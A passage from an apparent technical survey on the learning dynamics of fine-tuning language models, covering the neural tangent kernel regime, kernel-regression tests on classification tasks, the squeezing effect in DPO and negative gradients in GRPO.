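$$\int\phi(a;\bar w)\,\big(r(a)-\tau f(a)-C\big)\,\pi(a)\,da=0\quad\text{for every }\bar w$$

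with $C$ a constant. If the units cover all possible weights and combinations of their features can approximate any function, the bracket itself must be zero. Then $f=r/\tau$ up to a constant and $\pi\propto\exp(r/\tau)$, which is the closed-form optimum of the RLHF objective with a uniform reference model. The harder part of the proof shows that units which cover all weights at the start continue to do so at any finite time, and that training avoids resting points that are not optimal.

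Earlier convergence proofs for neural policy gradients mostly relied on the lazy regime, so this result shows that reinforcement learning theory can work without it. The theorem identifies where training can stop, but not the path it takes or how fast it proceeds. Unlike kernel regression, it also gives no formula for the network's prediction on a new input. It requires a network with one hidden layer whose starting units are spread over all possible weights, whereas a pretrained transformer is deep and starts from weights produced by long training.

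## Tests of the kernel regime in supervised fine-tuning

Researchers can test whether fine-tuning happens in the kernel regime in two ways. They can classify examples by kernel regression with the starting kernel and compare the accuracy with that of a fine-tuned model. They can also fine-tune the model and measure whether its outputs and kernel change as the linearised model requires. Kernel regression can succeed as long as the starting gradients are good features for the task, so fine-tuning could still reach a similar accuracy in a different way.

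### Fourteen classification tasks

Malladi and colleagues ran both kinds of test in 2023. Kernel regression had already come within 6 percentage points of fine-tuning on several image tasks, and they wanted to know whether it would do as well on language. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, which has 125 million parameters, on 14 classification tasks, each phrased as a fill-in-the-blank problem with two to six candidate words. For each task they drew five random training sets with 16 examples per class and five with 64 per class.

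The table gives average test scores for fine-tuning with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and then for kernel regression. The last column comes from a smaller experiment with three training sets per task.

| Task | 16 per class | 64 per class | 512 per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 89.0 / 88.3 | 89.7 / 89.2 | 92.0 / 91.0 |
| MRPC (paraphrase) | 73.9 / 73.4 | 82.8 / 79.2 | 89.2 / 80.7 |
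| MNLI (entailment) | 59.2 / 53.0 | 68.7 / 60.4 | 78.4 / 67.4 |
| TREC (type of question) | 80.3 / 56.0 | 93.2 / 77.8 | 97.2 / 88.2 |

Malladi and colleagues count a task as solved if kernel regression reaches at least 90% of the fine-tuned score. They report in their summary that it solved 12 of the 14 tasks, and that 8 of those also showed kernel behaviour during training. Elsewhere in the paper, they say it came within 10% of fine-tuning on 10 tasks. Applying the 90% rule to the average SGD scores gives 11 solved tasks. The other three are TREC, MNLI and SNLI, the last two of which ask whether one sentence follows from another.

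The kernel's scores are not forecasts of particular training runs. Malladi and colleagues used a validation set to choose how strongly to regularise the regression and how to scale its targets against the pretrained logits. They note that kernel regression can give less weight to unusual examples, which may be why it sometimes beats fine-tuning. With 16 examples per class on MR, another sentiment task, kernel regression scored 84.7 and fine-tuning scored 83.2. The two scores should have been equal if training had followed the kernel exactly.

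The gap also widens with more data. Excluding TREC, it averages about 2 points with 16 examples per class, 3 with 64 and 4 with 512. Training runs were longer on the larger sets, so the weights could move further from their starting point. The few-shot results may therefore not extend to ordinary fine-tuning, which often uses thousands of examples.

The results for Adam are harder to interpret. On TREC with 16 examples per class, Adam reached 79.6, while the asymmetric sign-based kernel that follows from the theory scored only 22.7. A symmetric version of that kernel, which has less theoretical justification, scored 58.1. Malladi and colleagues suspect that the asymmetric kernel scored so low because of the unusual method needed to solve a regression with it. On most tasks the two kernels performed about equally well.

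### How much the thresholds allow

A run counted as showing kernel behaviour only if it met two conditions besides the 90% rule. The linearised model, evaluated at the fine-tuned weights, had to recover at least 50% of the improvement from fine-tuning. The kernel's entries also had to change by less than 2.0 on average, relative to their size. Malladi and colleagues set all three thresholds by hand and advise readers to look at the underlying numbers, which is good advice because the thresholds are lenient.

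On CR, a dataset of customer reviews, the pretrained model scores 86.2, and fine-tuning on 16 examples per class raises this to 93.3. A kernel that didn't improve on the pretrained model would still reach 92% of the fine-tuned score and pass the test. The kernel scored 93.2, so it achieved nearly all of the improvement from fine-tuning, which is much stronger evidence for the kernel regime than passing the test.

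The linearisation results vary a lot between tasks. With Adam and 64 examples per class, fine-tuning raised SST-2 accuracy from 79.0% to 89.3%, and the linearised model reached 88.6%, or 93% of the improvement. It recovered only 40% of the improvement on QNLI, which asks whether a passage answers a question, and 35% on MNLI. With 16 examples per class, the linearised model scored 43.6% on MNLI, below the pretrained model's 48.1%. Even a recovery of just over 50% would be weak evidence for the kernel regime, because the two-weight network in section 4 recovers two thirds while its kernel quadruples.

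The limit on kernel change is the loosest of the three. If every entry of a kernel tripled, the relative change would be exactly 2, and if the kernel vanished, it would be 1. The average change on SST-2 was 0.39 with 16 examples per class and 0.66 with 64. On SNLI, where kernel regression failed, it was 0.58 and 0.75. TREC stood out, at 2.87 and 9.63, but otherwise the measure barely separates successes from failures. A kernel that changes by 0.66 is also hard to describe as nearly constant. Such a change would matter less if every entry had grown by the same factor, but an average over entries cannot distinguish uniform growth from a change in the kernel's shape.

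### What the prompt contributes

Developers can also fine-tune a classifier without a prompt, by adding a new output layer for the task. Malladi and colleagues tested this with 16 examples per class, training the new layer by itself first so that fine-tuning did not start with random weights in that layer. Fine-tuning then scored 79.7 on SST-2 and 86.6 on CR, while the kernel scored 62.3 and 67.5. With a prompt, the gap was below one point on both tasks.

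Another experiment kept the blank but removed the words around it, so that "great" or "terrible" directly followed the review. Fine-tuning still scored 88.1 on SST-2, almost as high as with the full prompt, but the kernel's score fell from 88.3 to 78.3. The network could adapt to an awkward prompt in a way that a fixed kernel could not. This fits the theory of natural tasks, in which kernel behaviour depends on the pretrained model already being close to a solution.

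The theory also offers a possible explanation for the TREC result. The prompt there is only a blank and a colon before the question, which Malladi and colleagues suggest gives the model too little information about the task. Consistent with this, the kernel scored slightly higher on TREC without a prompt (58.7) than with one (56.0). For MNLI and SNLI, they note that placing "Maybe" between the two sentences makes the text ungrammatical.

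These explanations came after the results, and the entailment tasks don't fit the theory well. On MNLI, the pretrained model scores 48.1, well above the 33 or so expected from guessing, yet kernel regression falls well short of fine-tuning. On RTE, a two-way entailment task, the pretrained model scores 53.1, close to guessing, yet kernel regression and fine-tuning both reach 60.0 with 16 examples per class. The pretrained model's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether kernel regression will work. Malladi and colleagues leave this as an open question.

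### Learning rates that reshape the kernel

The two kinds of test give the most clearly different results on AG News, a task of sorting articles by topic. With 16 examples per class, the sign-based kernel scored 83.6 and fine-tuning with Adam scored 84.0, but the fine-tuning runs did not show kernel behaviour. Malladi and colleagues propose that the learning rate explains this. Since the kernel can solve the task, a very small learning rate should be enough, but they chose the rate by validation accuracy, and the best one was large enough to take the model out of the kernel regime.

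This is an inference from the kernel's success. They did not train at a much smaller learning rate and measure the kernel again, and the Adam learning rates they searched differ by only a factor of five. If the inference is right, the kernel regime depends on the training run as well as the model and the task, and developers who tune for accuracy may routinely leave that regime.

Separate evidence suggests that large learning rates change the kernel. Gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the error along a direction of curvature $\mu$ by $1-\eta\mu$ at each step, so the error grows if $\mu$ exceeds $2/\eta$. In many networks the largest curvature, called the sharpness, rises to about this value and then oscillates around it, which is known as the edge of stability. With a squared loss, the sharpness is nearly proportional to the largest eigenvalue of the kernel. A linearised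 model would diverge above the threshold because its kernel is fixed, but a real network can move to weights where the curvature is lower, which changes its kernel.

Jiang, Cohen and Li (2025), in *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel at the Edge of Stability*, trained small networks from the same starting weights to roughly the same loss, using different learning rates. They measured how well the kernel matched the targets $y$ with

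$$\frac{y^{\top}Ky}{\|y\|^2\,\|K\|_F}$$

where $\|K\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $K$. The measure is 1 when $K$ is a multiple of $yy^{\top}$, in which case training pushes the outputs straight towards the targets. Higher learning rates gave higher final values. In a fully connected network trained on about 2,000 images, the alignment rose by 0.003 to 0.0065 per step while the sharpness was falling. While the sharpness was rising, it changed by 0.0003 or −0.0014 per step.

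Their theory for a two-layer linear network shows how two runs can fit the same data but end with different kernels. Under their assumptions, the first layer sends the training inputs to a single pattern $v$, the second multiplies it by a number $c$, and the kernel is

$$K=c^2X^{\top}X+vv^{\top}$$

where $X$ holds the inputs. Once the network fits the targets, $cv=y$, and the second summand becomes $yy^{\top}/c^2$. Halving $c$ leaves the outputs unchanged but makes the part aligned with the targets 16 times as large relative to the other part. Jiang and colleagues argue that the phases of falling sharpness help to bring about this shift.

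Their main experiments used full-batch gradient descent and a squared loss on linear and vision networks, which is very different from fine-tuning a language model with Adam. They report similar results for SGD and for language transformers, which makes the explanation for AG News more plausible but doesn't confirm it. A direct test would be to fine-tune one language model on one task to the same loss at several learning rates, and compare the kernels.

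### Keeping the weights close

The penalty from section 4 on moving away from the starting weights is a way to enforce the kernel regime. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* tests this penalty on RoBERTa-base with rank-8 LoRA, using SST-2 and CoLA, where the model judges whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable. For each penalty strength $\lambda$, the table shows how far the weights had moved, the KL divergence between the predictions of the network and those of its linearised version, and the network's accuracy. All values come from a single point in training.

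| $\lambda$ | CoLA: distance | KL | Accuracy | SST-2: distance | KL | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.210 | 79.7 | 2.52 | 0.540 | 91.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.160 | 80.2 | 1.59 | 0.578 | 92.4 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.179 | 80.2 | 0.52 | 0.545 | 92.8 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.138 | 79.6 | 0.34 | 0.433 | 91.2 |
| 50 | 0.28 | 0.106 | 74.6 | 0.29 | 0.320 | 89.3 |

Accuracy is maintained up to $\lambda=10$. At $\lambda=50$, the predictions are closest to the linearised ones, but accuracy is 5.1 points lower on CoLA and 2.3 points lower on SST-2 than with no penalty. The trade-off therefore begins between 10 and 50, but the paper's experiments include no values in between.

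The penalty reduces the movement of the weights much more than it reduces the gap between the network and its linearised model. On SST-2, the weights move 87% less at $\lambda=10$ than without a penalty, but the KL divergence is only 20% smaller. A weak penalty can widen the gap, since the KL divergence on SST-2 is higher at $\lambda=0.1$ and $\lambda=1$ than at $\lambda=0$. If the KL figures are per-example averages in nats, a value of 0.433 corresponds roughly to the network giving an answer probability 0.93 and the linearised model giving it 0.5. So at the strongest penalty that preserves accuracy, the linearised model may still make quite different predictions from the network.

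The same paper also proposes using the kernel to estimate, before training, how well a fine-tune will go. It computes the kernel on 32 training examples, adds a small constant to the largest and smallest eigenvalues, and takes their ratio. A lower ratio should mean easier training. When LoRA trained the key weights in three attention layers, accuracy rose as the ratio fell across all four datasets, from 73.3% on CoLA (ratio 2,320) to 89.5% on IMDb film reviews (ratio 9.6). Results for GPT-2 and OPT-125M, two small decoder models, followed a broadly similar pattern.

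But four datasets can differ in difficulty for many reasons, and the ratio was much less informative within a dataset. On IMDb it ranged from 9.6 to 5,899 depending on which weights LoRA trained, while accuracy stayed between 89.49% and 89.56%. The paper argues that the added constant should change with the number and type of trained weights. If so, comparing these ratios with each other is unfair. The GPT-2 and OPT experiments did not compare the trained models with their linearised versions, so they did not test the kernel regime.

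### A kernel that grows but keeps its direction

*Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* examines larger decoder models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, during LoRA training on financial sentiment. It compares the kernel at each point in training with the initial kernel by flattening both matrices into vectors and computing their cosine similarity. The similarity stayed above 0.99, although the kernel's magnitude changed. The paper calls training "NTK-like" on an interval if the similarity never drops below $1-\epsilon$ for some small $\epsilon$.

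Under this condition, one can correct for the kernel's growth by measuring training on a different clock:

$$u(t)=\int_0^t a(\tau)\,d\tau,\qquad a(t)=\frac{\langle K_t,K_0\rangle}{\|K_0\|_F^2}$$

If the kernel doubles without changing direction, $a=2$ and the new clock runs twice as fast. The paper proves that on this clock the outputs follow the starting kernel, up to an error of at most

$$\eta\,\|K_0\|_F\,\frac{\sqrt{2\epsilon}}{1-\epsilon}\,\|g\|$$

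where $g$ is again the derivative of the loss with respect to the outputs.

In the two-prompt example from section 4, the linearised model has errors of 0.21 and 0.16 at $t=1$. If the kernel were twice as large from the start, the network would reach the same state at $t=0.5$. The output on the third, untrained prompt would still rise by 0.67 in the end, as long as its kernel values with the training prompts doubled too.

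A cosine of 0.99 still allows large relative errors in the parts of a task that a model learns slowly, because the cosine mostly reflects what the model learns fastest. At $\epsilon=0.01$, the error can be 14% of $\eta\|K_0\|_F\|g\|$, an upper bound on the change the starting kernel can produce in one step. For parts that the kernel learns slowly, this error can exceed the predicted change. Suppose a kernel has eigenvalues 10 and 0.1, and training raises the second to 1. The cosine is still 0.996, but the model now learns the second component ten times as fast as predicted, and rescaling time equally for both components cannot correct this. The eigenvalues of real kernels can be even more widely spread. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* found that, in five samples of a LoRA kernel on RoBERTa-base, the largest eigenvalues were more than a thousand times the smallest.

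The kernel calculation adds another uncertainty. The full kernel of an 8-billion-parameter model takes too much computation, so the Llama and Qwen study sums all the outputs for an input and takes the gradient of the sum. This gives the right answer if the gradients of different outputs are nearly orthogonal, and the measured similarities were below 0.02. But a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about a billion pairs of different outputs, so even small similarities can add up unless they cancel. If the outputs are logits, their sum can also change without affecting the softmax probabilities, because adding the same number to every logit leaves them unchanged.

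The study also compares kernel regression with fine-tuning on 1,000 examples per dataset, and treats the similar scores as evidence that a fixed kernel describes the training dynamics. Including the untrained model changes the comparison. Its column in the table below averages the paper's scores for the individual tasks.

| Domain | Untrained | Fine-tuned | Kernel regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 72.47 | 77.27 | 71.57 |
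| Law | 58.90 | 52.35 | 54.45 |
| Psychology | 78.80 | 85.10 | 88.40 |

Kernel regression passes the 90% test in all three domains, but so does the untrained model. In finance, fine-tuning raised the average score by 4.8 points, while kernel regression lowered it by 0.9. In the other two domains, kernel regression changed the score in the same direction as fine-tuning, including in law, where both lowered it. These results weakly support kernel regression as a substitute for fine-tuning, and they do not test the path of training.

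The study's main experiment gives better evidence that the kernel is useful. The training set combined 1,000 domain examples with 9,000 general examples that had high kernel values with the domain data. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 76.6 across eight tasks, compared with 74.3 when the general examples were chosen at random and 74.9 when they were chosen for similar hidden embeddings. Qwen3-8B reached 78.6 with kernel selection, compared with 77.7 for the best rival method. The kernel evidently carries some information about how training on one example affects performance on others. But choosing useful data only requires ranking examples roughly, which the kernel could do even if the linearised model predicted the outputs badly.

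These evaluations score short answers to classification and multiple-choice questions, even where the training responses contained written-out reasoning. Long answers are much harder to test because the kernel has a row and a column for every possible token at every position. For two 500-token answers and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the kernel has about 256 trillion entries. To avoid this problem, Malladi and colleagues kept only the logits of the label words, and the Llama and Qwen study added all the outputs together. Neither method can track how fine-tuning changes the probability of each token in a long answer.

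## A kernel recomputed at every step, and the squeezing effect

Researchers can also use the kernel without assuming that it stays constant. At step $t$ they compute the eNTK at the current weights, $K_t$, and apply it to the next step only:

$$z_{t+1}(x_o)-z_t(x_o)=-\eta\,K_t(x_o,x_u)\,g_u+O(\eta^2)$$

If the steps are small, the recomputed kernel closely predicts how each step changes the output of any smooth network, in or out of the kernel regime. In the two-weight network $f=ab$ from section 4, with a target of 4 and $\eta=0.01$, the recomputed kernel predicts that the next step will add 0.060 when the output is 3. The step actually adds 0.0603, while the kernel frozen at the start predicts 0.020.

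$K_{t+1}$ depends on the weights after the step, so we can't compute it without taking the step. We can use a recomputed kernel to explain a run that has already happened, but to forecast only one step ahead, and its accuracy is not evidence that the run is in the kernel regime. To forecast further, we have to assume something about how the kernel changes. Ren and Sutherland assume that relative influence stays roughly stable, which still has to be tested.

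### Three factors

Ren and Sutherland write the effect of one step on log-probabilities as

$$\Delta\log\pi(\cdot\mid x_o)=-\eta\,A(x_o)\,K_t(x_o,x_u)\,g_u+O(\eta^2),\qquad A(x_o)=I-\mathbf 1\,\pi(\cdot\mid x_o)^{\top}$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones. The kernel $K_t$ and the loss gradient $g_u$ are as in section 1. The softmax term $A$ subtracts the average logit change, weighted by the current probabilities, because raising every logit equally has no effect. Of the three factors, only $K_t$ depends on the network's internal gradients. The other two depend on the current probabilities and the loss.

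For longer responses, the contributions of all positions in the training response add up. This assumes the response is fixed in advance, as in SFT and DPO. Ren and Sutherland therefore say their framework does not directly cover RLHF, where the model generates the responses during training.

### Pushing down an unlikely token

Suppose training lowers the probability of token $y$ at one context, and only $W$ can change. The step changes the logits by $\epsilon(\pi-e_y)$, where $\epsilon$ is the learning rate times $\|h\|^2$. The logit of $y$ falls, and every other logit rises in proportion to its token's current probability. For small $\epsilon$,

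$$\Delta\log\pi_i\approx\epsilon\Big(\pi_i+\pi_y-\mathbb 1[i=y]-\sum_v\pi_v^2\Big)$$

A token other than $y$ therefore gains only if its probability exceeds $\sum_v\pi_v^2-\pi_y$. With four tokens, a step of $\epsilon=1$ against the least likely one gives:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Change in logit | +0.60 | +0.20 | +0.15 | −0.95 |
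| Probability after | 0.71 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

The threshold here is 0.375, which only token 1 exceeds. Its probability rises by 0.11, but token 4 could lose at most 0.05, so most of the gain comes from tokens 2 and 3, which the loss did not target. A second step of the same size gives probabilities of 0.82, 0.11, 0.07 and 0.003. Ren and Sutherland call this shift of probability towards token 1 the squeezing effect.

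Two parts of the squeezing effect provably hold for steps of any size: the penalised token loses probability, and the most likely of the other tokens gains. The effect on the rest depends on the starting distribution. If all tokens start equally likely, the unpenalised ones share the gain equally. If one token dominates, as is common in a pretrained model, nearly all the others lose probability. Larger learning rates and longer hidden embeddings amplify the effect.

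Squeezing is also stronger when the penalised token is already unlikely. If the same step penalises token 1, the most likely token, instead of token 4, the probabilities become 0.46, 0.28, 0.20 and 0.06, so every other token gains. This gives Ren and Sutherland a reason to expect trouble when DPO uses responses from people or other models, because those responses often contain tokens to which the model being trained assigns low probability, whereas its own responses mostly contain likely ones.

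A positive push shrinks as its token's probability approaches one. A negative push has length $\sqrt{1-2\pi_y+\sum_v\pi_v^2}$, which grows towards $\sqrt2$ as the penalised token's probability approaches zero and another token's approaches one. DPO limits the push with the factor $1-a$, which doesn't account for how unlikely the dispreferred response is. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), on models that take images as well as text, argues that this limit is often too weak for "easy negatives", dispreferred responses that the model already finds implausible.

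### When the softmax terms cancel

In DPO with one-token answers, both tokens share a context, so $\pi$ cancels from the combined push, as in section 2. In the example, a unit step with token 2 preferred to token 4 changes the probabilities to 0.46, 0.41, 0.11 and 0.01. The most likely token becomes less likely, so there is no squeezing. Squeezing therefore cannot explain the falls in probability in Razin and colleagues' one-token experiments. Those falls require the hidden embeddings to move.

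With longer answers, the two responses have different contexts after the first token on which they disagree. Each later token of the dispreferred response receives a negative push with its own $\pi$, and nothing at that context cancels it. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge the cancellation and leave the interplay of the two pushes to future work.

These pushes can reach the preferred response only through the kernel. In the last-layer model, a push at context $c$ changes the logits at another context $c'$ by $\eta\langle h_c,h_{c'}\rangle\,(\pi(\cdot\mid c)-e_y)$, which raises the tokens that are likely at $c$, whether or not they are likely at $c'$. The most likely token is therefore guaranteed to gain only at the context where the push originates. Suppose tokens 1 and 2 swap probabilities at $c'$, so that token 1 has 0.20 and token 2 has 0.60, and the push from the example arrives at full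 strength. Token 1 then rises to 0.28 and token 2 falls to 0.57.

### Fourteen kinds of answer

Ren and Sutherland tested the account on six small open models: four Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and two Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 and 1.8 billion. They trained the models on 5,000 examples from either Anthropic's HH preference dataset or UltraFeedback. For 500 of the training prompts, they tracked the average log-probability of 14 kinds of response, including the preferred and dispreferred answers, rephrasings of both, answers to other questions and scrambled words.

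During SFT, the preferred answer's log-probability kept rising, while those of rephrasings, the dispreferred answer and unrelated English sentences rose slightly and then fell. The decomposition accounts for this because learning one answer also raises similar ones through the kernel, but this effect weakens as the model learns the answer, and the other probabilities then fall because the total must sum to one. Scrambled words fell throughout, which fits a kernel that links them only weakly to normal text. As a check, Ren and Sutherland trained one model on the dispreferred answers instead. The rephrasings of those answers declined more slowly, and the rephrasings of the preferred answers lost their advantage.

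By contrast, the log-probability of answers to other training questions, measured after the wrong question, kept rising during SFT. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this could explain some hallucinations, in which a model uses facts or phrases from one training answer to respond to an unrelated question. But the average log-probabilities stayed below −100, so the model would almost never give a whole training answer to the wrong question. It is more plausible that the model borrows phrases, though the curves do not measure this.

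Under DPO, the gap between preferred and dispreferred answers widened, but both lost probability. The preferred answer sometimes rose briefly first. Rephrasings of both answers also lost probability, though those of the preferred answer fell more slowly. To find where the probability had gone, Ren and Sutherland recorded the model's most likely token at each position in the preferred answer. The summed log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs. In SFT, the log-probability of the preferred answer itself had risen only from −130 to −90. This concentration of probability may also explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after long DPO training.

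The rise shows that predictions became much more concentrated, as the squeezing account predicts. It is weaker evidence for the exact mechanism, because these positions belong to the preferred answer, while the unbalanced negative pushes act on the dispreferred one. Ren and Sutherland's comparison of SFT lengths supports the account more directly. They ran DPO after 0, 1 or 10 epochs of SFT with the same learning rate, and the likelihood of all the tracked answers fell faster after longer SFT. The account predicts this because longer SFT makes the distribution more peaked and the dispreferred answer less likely.

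### Is relative influence stable?

These explanations cover many epochs, so they depend on the stability premise. Ren and Sutherland computed the kernel directly on 200 images for a small classifier of handwritten digits. The kernel's size changed a lot during training, but the ranking of which digits influenced each other most became fairly stable.

The full kernel of a language model was too expensive to compute, so they tracked a lower bound on its size:

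$$\frac{\|\Delta\log\pi\|^2}{\|A\|^2\,\|g\|^2}\;\le\;\eta^2\,\|K_t\|^2$$

The bound stayed relatively steady for most kinds of response in both SFT and DPO. This supports the premise only weakly, because a lower bound can stay steady while the kernel grows, and a norm cannot show whether the influence has changed direction.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides a second check, using an approximate kernel for the first token of the response. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals of toxic prompts, and tracked how strongly toxic prompts were linked to harmless ones that look toxic, such as "How to kill a python process". After normalisation, the link stayed strong and fairly stable throughout training, and the models learned to refuse both kinds of prompt. The measure is again a norm, averaged over 25 prompts of each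 kind, so it could miss changes in individual pairs. The stability is also specific to this kind of training. When Lu and colleagues added a stage before this fine-tuning to separate the two kinds of prompt in the hidden layers, the models refused fewer harmless prompts.

### Making the bad answer likelier first

If DPO does harm by penalising unlikely answers, making those answers more likely beforehand should help. Ren and Sutherland therefore ran SFT on both the preferred and the dispreferred answers before ordinary DPO. They tested this on Qwen1.5-1.8B with the HH data and used two other language models to compare the resulting model's answers with those of the standard pipeline on 1,000 test prompts.

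| DPO epochs | Win rate, judged by GPT-3.5 Turbo | Win rate, judged by Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

The modified model was slightly worse before DPO, as expected after training on bad answers, but better afterwards. The learning curves match the proposed reason. During DPO, the log-probability of the tracked answers fell more slowly, and that of the most likely tokens dropped at the start instead of rising. The modified pipeline also included twice as much SFT data, but longer SFT had sped up the decline under DPO in the earlier comparison, so the extra training alone probably does not explain the improvement. The size of the benefit is less certain, since the judges' results differ by up to 14 points. The comparison also leaves out degenerate answers, such as endless repetition, the failure that squeezing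 should cause. Ren and Sutherland report that these were less common with their method.

### Negative gradients in GRPO

Reinforcement learning also pushes down the probability of some responses, since GRPO gives negative weights to those with below-average rewards. The responses are fixed once the model has written them, so the same one-step analysis applies to the update that follows. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren's doctoral thesis, applies this analysis to GRPO and attributes squeezing to badly applied gradient ascent, not to negative gradients themselves.

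Squeezing should be weaker in GRPO, because the model writes the penalised responses itself and so mostly chooses tokens it considers likely. At the first token, the softmax terms also cancel. The weights $\hat A_i$ in a group sum to zero, so the combined push on the first token's logits is

$$\sum_i\hat A_i\,(e_{y_{i,1}}-\pi)=\sum_i\hat A_i\,e_{y_{i,1}}$$

If two of eight responses are correct, for instance, each correct one has weight +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. These weights sum to zero, so the softmax terms cancel at the first token, provided every response's first token counts equally. A version of GRPO that divides by each response's own length breaks this exact cancellation. At later positions, the weights of the responses that still share a context usually do not sum to zero, so softmax terms remain.

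In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) found that correct responses can still gain very little probability or even lose some, which they call lazy likelihood displacement. For each mathematics question, they generated eight responses, made a single GRPO update from the original weights and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct responses. In a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters, this log-probability fell for a sizeable share of questions. When they removed the negative weights, the gains were often several times larger. In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, however, correct responses to some questions gained less without the negative weights.

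Their explanation involves the penalised tokens themselves more than the most likely ones. In one example, a model had to count the odd primes below 30. A wrong response followed the right method but left 29 out of its final list. GRPO penalised the whole response, including steps that the correct response shares. Under the unconstrained-features model, Deng and colleagues estimate the harm from the $k'$-th token of wrong response $j$ as

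$$s_{j,k'}=\sum_i\sum_k\alpha_{k,k'}\,\langle h_{i,k},h_{j,k'}\rangle$$

where $i$ runs over the correct responses, $k$ over their tokens, and $\alpha$ compares prediction errors as in section 3. Unlike CHES, the estimate keeps the actual values of these coefficients, but like CHES it does not require the embeddings to move. A version that sums over whole responses identified five of the ten questions with the smallest gains in the DeepSeek model, and six of ten in the Qwen model. Random selection would find about two.

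To use the estimate in training, Deng and colleagues reduce the penalty on the most harmful tokens, a method they call NTHR. After a single update, it improved the correct responses far more than sparing the same number of random tokens did. They then ran full training and averaged the scores on five mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with NTHR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 9.5 | 11.7 | 12.7 |
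| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 23.1 | 27.0 | 28.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 19.1 | 41.1 | 41.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.4 | 33.9 | 36.3 |

The improvements are consistent but fragile. The largest, for the 3-billion-parameter model, comes from a 12.5-point rise on AMC. Each AMC problem is worth 2.5 points, so the rise amounts to five problems. On the other four benchmarks, the two methods average 33.6 and 33.5.

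Negative gradients were useful overall. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 39.8 when trained only on correct responses, below ordinary GRPO, and 40.0 when the penalty was reduced on every token of the wrong responses. Raising the probability of known correct responses therefore does not by itself make a model more accurate.

### What rests on the softmax alone

Parts of this analysis hold in any network, however much its features change. The push on the logits still has the form $\pi-e_y$, and the cancellations in one-token DPO and at the first token in GRPO still occur. A small enough gradient step to lower $\log\pi(y)$ always lowers the probability of $y$ at that context, because $\log\pi(y)$ changes at a rate of minus the squared length of its gradient.

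The most likely token's gain in probability is less certain. It follows from the softmax only if the kernel of the context with itself is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, as it is in the last-layer model. If the embedding also changes, a training step that lowers one token's logit also lowers the logits of tokens with similar rows in $W$.

The four-token example can show this. Let $h$ have length one, and let each row of $W$ lie along $h$, with the length that its logit requires. Now add to the rows of tokens 1 and 4 a shared component of length 4 at right angles to $h$. This leaves all the probabilities unchanged, but it changes what happens when training penalises token 4 and the embedding is free to move:

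| Rate of change of log-probability | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only $W$ trained | +0.23 | −0.18 | −0.23 | −1.33 |
| $W$ and $h$ trained | −0.67 | +2.41 | +1.80 | −7.02 |

The most likely token now loses probability along with the penalised one, and the tokens that lost probability under squeezing gain it. Ren and Sutherland's DPO curves do not fully distinguish these cases, because they plot the probability of whichever token is most likely at each measurement. If token 2 overtook token 1, such a curve could start to rise again even though token 1 had lost probability. Tracking the token that was most likely before DPO would distinguish the two explanations.

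## Separating the output layer's contribution from that of changing features

Whether penalising a token squeezes probability towards the most likely one depends on how much of the kernel comes from training $W$ and how much from moving the hidden embeddings. The eNTK splits exactly into these two parts. Since the logits are $z(x)=Wh_x$, a small change in the weights changes them by

$$dz(x)=dW\,h_x+W J_x\,d\theta_h$$

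where $\theta_h$ stands for the weights below the output layer and $J_x$ for the derivatives of $h_x$ with respect to them. Multiplying the derivatives for two contexts gives

$$K(x_o,x_u)=\underbrace{\langle h_{x_o},h_{x_u}\rangle\,I}_{\text{output-layer part}}+\underbrace{W J_{x_o}J_{x_u}^{\top}W^{\top}}_{\text{feature part}}$$

The last-layer model keeps only the output-layer part, so the feature part is what that model leaves out of a single step. Over many steps, the two parts affect each other. Changing the embeddings changes their inner products, and therefore the output-layer part, while training $W$ changes the feature part, which contains $W$ twice. The formula also requires $W$ to be separate from the weights below it. Some language models also use $W$ to encode input tokens, which adds cross terms.

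The literature's names for these two parts are confusing. In *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, Tomihari and Sato (2024) call the output-layer part "pre-train-effective" and the feature part "FT-effective". In his 2026 paper on reinforcement learning, Tomihari calls them the Representation and Gradient components, although the Representation component is the one that remains when representations do not change.

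### How fine-tuning can distort good features

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared training a whole network with training only its output layer, which researchers call linear probing. They studied classifiers that need a new output layer, usually with random starting weights. Their theory uses a two-layer linear network $f(x)=v^{\top}Bx$, where $B$ computes the features and $v$ is the output layer. Its kernel is

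$$K(x,x')=\langle Bx,Bx'\rangle+\|v\|^2\langle x,x'\rangle$$

The feature part is zero for inputs at right angles to each other, so training changes the features of inputs that resemble the training data but not the features of inputs perpendicular to it. However, all inputs share $v$, which adapts to the changed features and then no longer suits the unchanged ones.

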